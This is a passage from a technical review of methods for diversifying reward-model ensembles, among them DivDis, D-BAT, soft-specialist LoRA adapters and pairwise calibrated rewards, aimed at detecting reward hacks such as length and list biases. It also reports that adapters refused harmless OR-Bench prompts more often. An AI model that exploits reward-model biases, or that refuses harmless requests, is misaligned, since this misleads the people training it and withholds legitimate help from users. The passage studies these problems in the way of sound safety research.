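Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, designed a method, DivDis, that chooses its inputs with this in mind. It trains several heads on one shared network. All the heads fit the labelled data, but the diversity term uses a separate set of unlabelled inputs from the setting where people will use the model. The full objective is

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

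The first term is the loss on labelled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions across the unlabelled inputs, which is zero if knowing one head's prediction doesn't help guess the other's. The last term keeps each head's overall mix of labels close to an expected mix $p(y)$, so that a head can't make the second term zero by giving the same answer everywhere.

Mutual information is a better target than plain disagreement. A head that always gives the opposite answer to another disagrees with it on everything, but relies on exactly the same features. For preference pairs in random order, each reward model picks the first response half the time, and the mutual information between two models depends only on how often they disagree:

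| Disagreement | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The table also shows a problem for reward models. The term is smallest when the two models disagree on 50% of the unlabelled pairs. If every pair has a right answer, one of the models is wrong each time they disagree, so fully minimising the term gives them an average error rate of at least 25% on those pairs. That is high if most of the pairs are easy. The term is more useful on pairs for which the training data leave the answer open.

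Lee and colleagues avoid this drawback by keeping only one head. After training, they collect labels for the unlabelled inputs on which the heads disagree most, 16 by default, and keep the head that gets the most right. They give the example of a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. One head may classify by the animal and another by the background, and a single labelled picture of a cow in the desert shows which head uses the animal.

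DivDis worked well on images and text. When a misleading feature predicted the training labels perfectly, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting beat two finetuning methods that used 128. A diverse set of heads can therefore contain a much better one than ordinary training finds. Keeping every head in an ensemble and penalising their disagreement is a different use of those heads, and Lee and colleagues tested classifiers, not reward models.

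#### D-BAT

The method in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), called D-BAT, also uses unlabelled inputs, but these come from outside the training distribution, and the models need not train together. In its simplest form it trains a second model $h_2$ against a finished first model $h_1$:

$$L(h_2;x,y) + \gamma\,A(h_1,h_2;\tilde x)$$

Here $(x,y)$ is a labelled example, $\tilde x$ is an unfamiliar unlabelled input, and $A$ falls as the two models disagree more. If the models give probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ that the first response in a preference pair is better, the chance that they choose differently is $p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2$, and a natural choice for $A$ is the negative logarithm of this chance. When the first model gives one answer a probability of 95%, $A$ is 2.35 if the second model gives the same answer 95% and 0.10 if it gives the other answer 95%. Training the second model this way rewards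 it for being wrong wherever the first is right, and only the labelled data and what the model has already learned counteract this. The experiments were on image classification.

#### Which reward hacks could this expose?

For a reward model, the obvious unlabelled inputs are pairs of responses sampled from the policy. They are easy to generate, and the ensemble needs to be reliable on them. The policy changes during reinforcement learning, so the sample would need regular updates.

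Training members to disagree would probably have different effects on two of the reward hacks that Eisenstein and colleagues found, lists and long summaries. The labels showed no overall preference for lists, so members that mildly favour lists and members that mildly disfavour them would fit the data almost equally well, and a diversity term could make the ensemble include both. For summaries, people slightly preferred longer ones. Members that fit the labels well will share some of that preference, and only data from outside the preference dataset can show that it is a bias.

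A convincing test would compare policies trained against an ensemble with the diversity term and one without it, using the same uncertainty penalty, with people judging the results at equal KL divergence. It would also check that the ensemble's members disagree more on responses the ensemble overrates than on good but unfamiliar ones. The diversity term could pass this test without changing average loss. Until such a test succeeds, the reply is a good reason to try these methods on reward models, but not evidence that they work there.

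### Letting members specialise

The methods so far reward difference for its own sake. Another approach lets members become different when this helps them to explain the data together. In May 2026 Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, applied it to ensembles of LoRA adapters on a frozen language model. Their adapters are policies trained by direct preference optimisation, so each has an implicit reward and a margin $m_j$ on every preference pair. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the loss on a pair is

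$$\ell_\alpha = -\frac1\alpha\log\Big(\frac1J\sum_j \sigma(m_j)^\alpha\Big)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this loss becomes the mean of the members' losses, as in separate training. At $\alpha = 1$, it is the log loss of the members' average probability. For values in between, a member that predicts the preference in a pair well partly compensates for members that predict it poorly.

The gradient shows how this produces specialists. Each member's ordinary gradient gets the weight

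$$w_j = \frac{\sigma(m_j)^\alpha}{\sum_k \sigma(m_k)^\alpha}$$

With margins of 3 and −1 and $\alpha = 0.8$, the first member gets a weight of 73% and the second 27%. Compared with separate training, this shifts the pair's influence towards the member that already ranks it correctly and leaves the other freer to learn from different pairs. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues call this soft routing. It needs no separate network to assign the examples, but it can only amplify existing differences. If all members are identical, they get equal weights and identical gradients. The authors note that their practical version has no term to prevent members from becoming identical, so diversity depends on the adapters' random starting values.

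The loss is less open to collusion than joint training on the mean margin, because it rises when members shift in opposite directions. At $\alpha = 0.8$, two members with margins of 1 and 1 have a loss of 0.313, and two with margins of 3 and −1 have a loss of 0.527. Some risk remains because 0.8 is not far from $\alpha = 1$, which amounts to joint training on averaged probabilities. Jeffares and colleagues found that this also performs poorly.

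#### When specialists win

Cordero-Encinar and colleagues give an example with two observations. A generalist gives each a probability of 0.3. Two specialists each give one observation a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.01. The generalist has a much better average log loss, 1.20 against 2.36, but the specialists have a higher average probability, 0.455 against 0.3. The ranking switches at $\alpha \approx 0.56$.

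With preference labels, a single reward model can represent an even split among people by giving the pair a margin of 0, because the probabilities of the two possible labels always sum to 1. Suppose half the labellers prefer each response. Two members with margins of 0 have a loss of 0.693, while two specialists with margins of 3 and −3 have a loss of 0.806 at $\alpha = 0.8$, so training favours margins of 0. More generally, the paper proves that if one model can match the true probabilities exactly and $\alpha$ is below 1, the expected loss is lowest when every member matches them. Members specialise when a single adapter can't fit all the pairs at once, not merely when labellers disagree.

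The same routing could limit the damage from bad labels. If one member already fits a group of corrupted pairs, those pairs have less influence on the others. But if all labellers share a bias, every member fits the biased pairs about equally well, so routing has no basis for assigning them to one member.

#### Results on refusals

To test the preference version, Cordero-Encinar and colleagues trained ten rank-4 adapters on each of three language models. They used UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and kept only pairs with a clear difference in rating. They then gave the adapters prompts from OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests. Each adapter answered every prompt 12 times, and a language model judged which answers were refusals. The table shows the variance of the refusal rate across adapters.

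| Language model | Hard but harmless, $\alpha = 0$ | Hard but harmless, $\alpha = 0.8$ | Harmful, $\alpha = 0$ | Harmful, $\alpha = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.054 | 0.118 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.045 | 0.096 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| Nemotron-3-8B | 0.060 | 0.141 | 0.047 | 0.046 |

Disagreement roughly doubled on the hard prompts and barely changed on the harmful ones. This makes it more useful as a warning than if it had risen everywhere, because the increase came where the right behaviour is less obvious.

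The average refusal rate on the hard prompts also rose, for example from 23% to 30% with Phi-3-mini. These prompts are harmless, so the average adapter became slightly worse. The rise doesn't explain the extra variance, because with Phi-3-mini the variance also went from 30% to 57% of the maximum possible for its average refusal rate.

The experiment tested policies, not separate reward models. It did not test whether disagreement predicts errors in a reward, or whether an ensemble trained this way is harder to exploit.

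### Matching the share of people who agree

Soft routing leaves it to training to decide what members disagree about. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, set a definite target instead. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, reward models with 70% of the ensemble's total weight should prefer it too. With weights $a_j$ that sum to 1, the ensemble's share of votes is

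$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_j a_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

The ensemble is pairwise calibrated to within $\varepsilon$ if the average squared difference between $\hat p$ and the true share of people is at most $\varepsilon$. This target uses only the sign of each margin, so prompt-dependent constants and very large margins cannot inflate it.

Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble whose size is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough, however many people there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known vote shares, so they build an approximate one, adding one member at a time. The first reward model trains on the vote shares. Each later model trains on the current ensemble's remaining errors, and the procedure then refits all the weights.

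Suppose a pair has a 70% share and the first model prefers the majority's response. The ensemble's share is then 100%, which leaves an error of −0.3. The next model's output can't go below zero, so training pushes it towards the minority's response. Weighting the two models 0.7 and 0.3 then matches the share exactly.

This is the only method in this section whose developers trained actual reward models. They trained ensembles of eight models from Llama-3-8B on four datasets with several votes per response pair. Three datasets used human votes, and the fourth substituted scores from other models. On new prompts, two to four members were enough to match the vote shares better than any single reward model that votes for one response in each pair. The gains tapered off at around six members.

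That baseline is weak because one model's vote can only predict a share of 0% or 100%. On a pair where 70% of annotators prefer one response, its squared error is at least 0.09, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 70% with a reward margin of 0.85. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an ensemble predicts human disagreement better than one ordinary reward model. The ensemble does provide a set of distinct rankings, each of which a developer could use to train a separate policy.

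Halpern and colleagues had each member rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The members' rankings were clearly distinct on all four datasets, though most alike for Reddit summaries. The comparison didn't include ensembles whose members differed only in random seed, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the calibration target.

The members don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people. Suppose people split evenly on two pairs of responses, one differing in length and the other in tone. Everyone who prefers the short answer might also prefer the formal tone, or the two preferences might be unrelated. Each pair splits 50/50 either way, so infinitely many sets of reward models can fit the same data.

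### Uncertainty and real disagreement

Most methods in this section treat disagreement between members as uncertainty about one target. If the target is the average person's preference, more data should bring the members of a good ensemble into agreement. In a pairwise calibrated ensemble, the members should keep disagreeing however much data there is, because people disagree with each other.

Confusing differences in preference with uncertainty can distort the policy's training. Suppose an ensemble contains three reward models trained to represent people who like detail and three trained to represent people who like brevity. When comparing a detailed answer with a brief one, the first three give margins of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 in favour of detail, and the others give −0.9, −1.0 and −1.1. The standard deviation is 1.5 across all six models but only 0.08 within each group, so there is little uncertainty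 about what either group wants. A penalty on the overall standard deviation would treat the detailed answer as if it were unfamiliar and steer the policy towards answers that neither group minds. A developer may want that, but it has little to do with preventing reward overoptimisation. A penalty on the variation within each group would target uncertainty alone.

Separating the two requires several votes on the same pair, and even a handful gives only a rough estimate. If 70% of people would prefer one response and four of them vote, the observed share has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so a two-two split is common despite the clear majority. Many preference datasets keep only the majority's choice, which removes this information.

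Disagreement among people can still help against a shared bias. In the earlier example, people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and all members of an ordinary ensemble learn this bias. In a pairwise calibrated ensemble, members with 40% of the weight would prefer the shorter answer, so a policy trained on the minimum of suitably scaled scores would gain nothing from length alone. This works only while people disagree, because if nearly all of them favour the longer answer, nearly all the members will too. Halpern and colleagues compared the members using best-of-n rankings and did not train policies against the ensemble, so it is unknown whether this protection would hold under optimisation.
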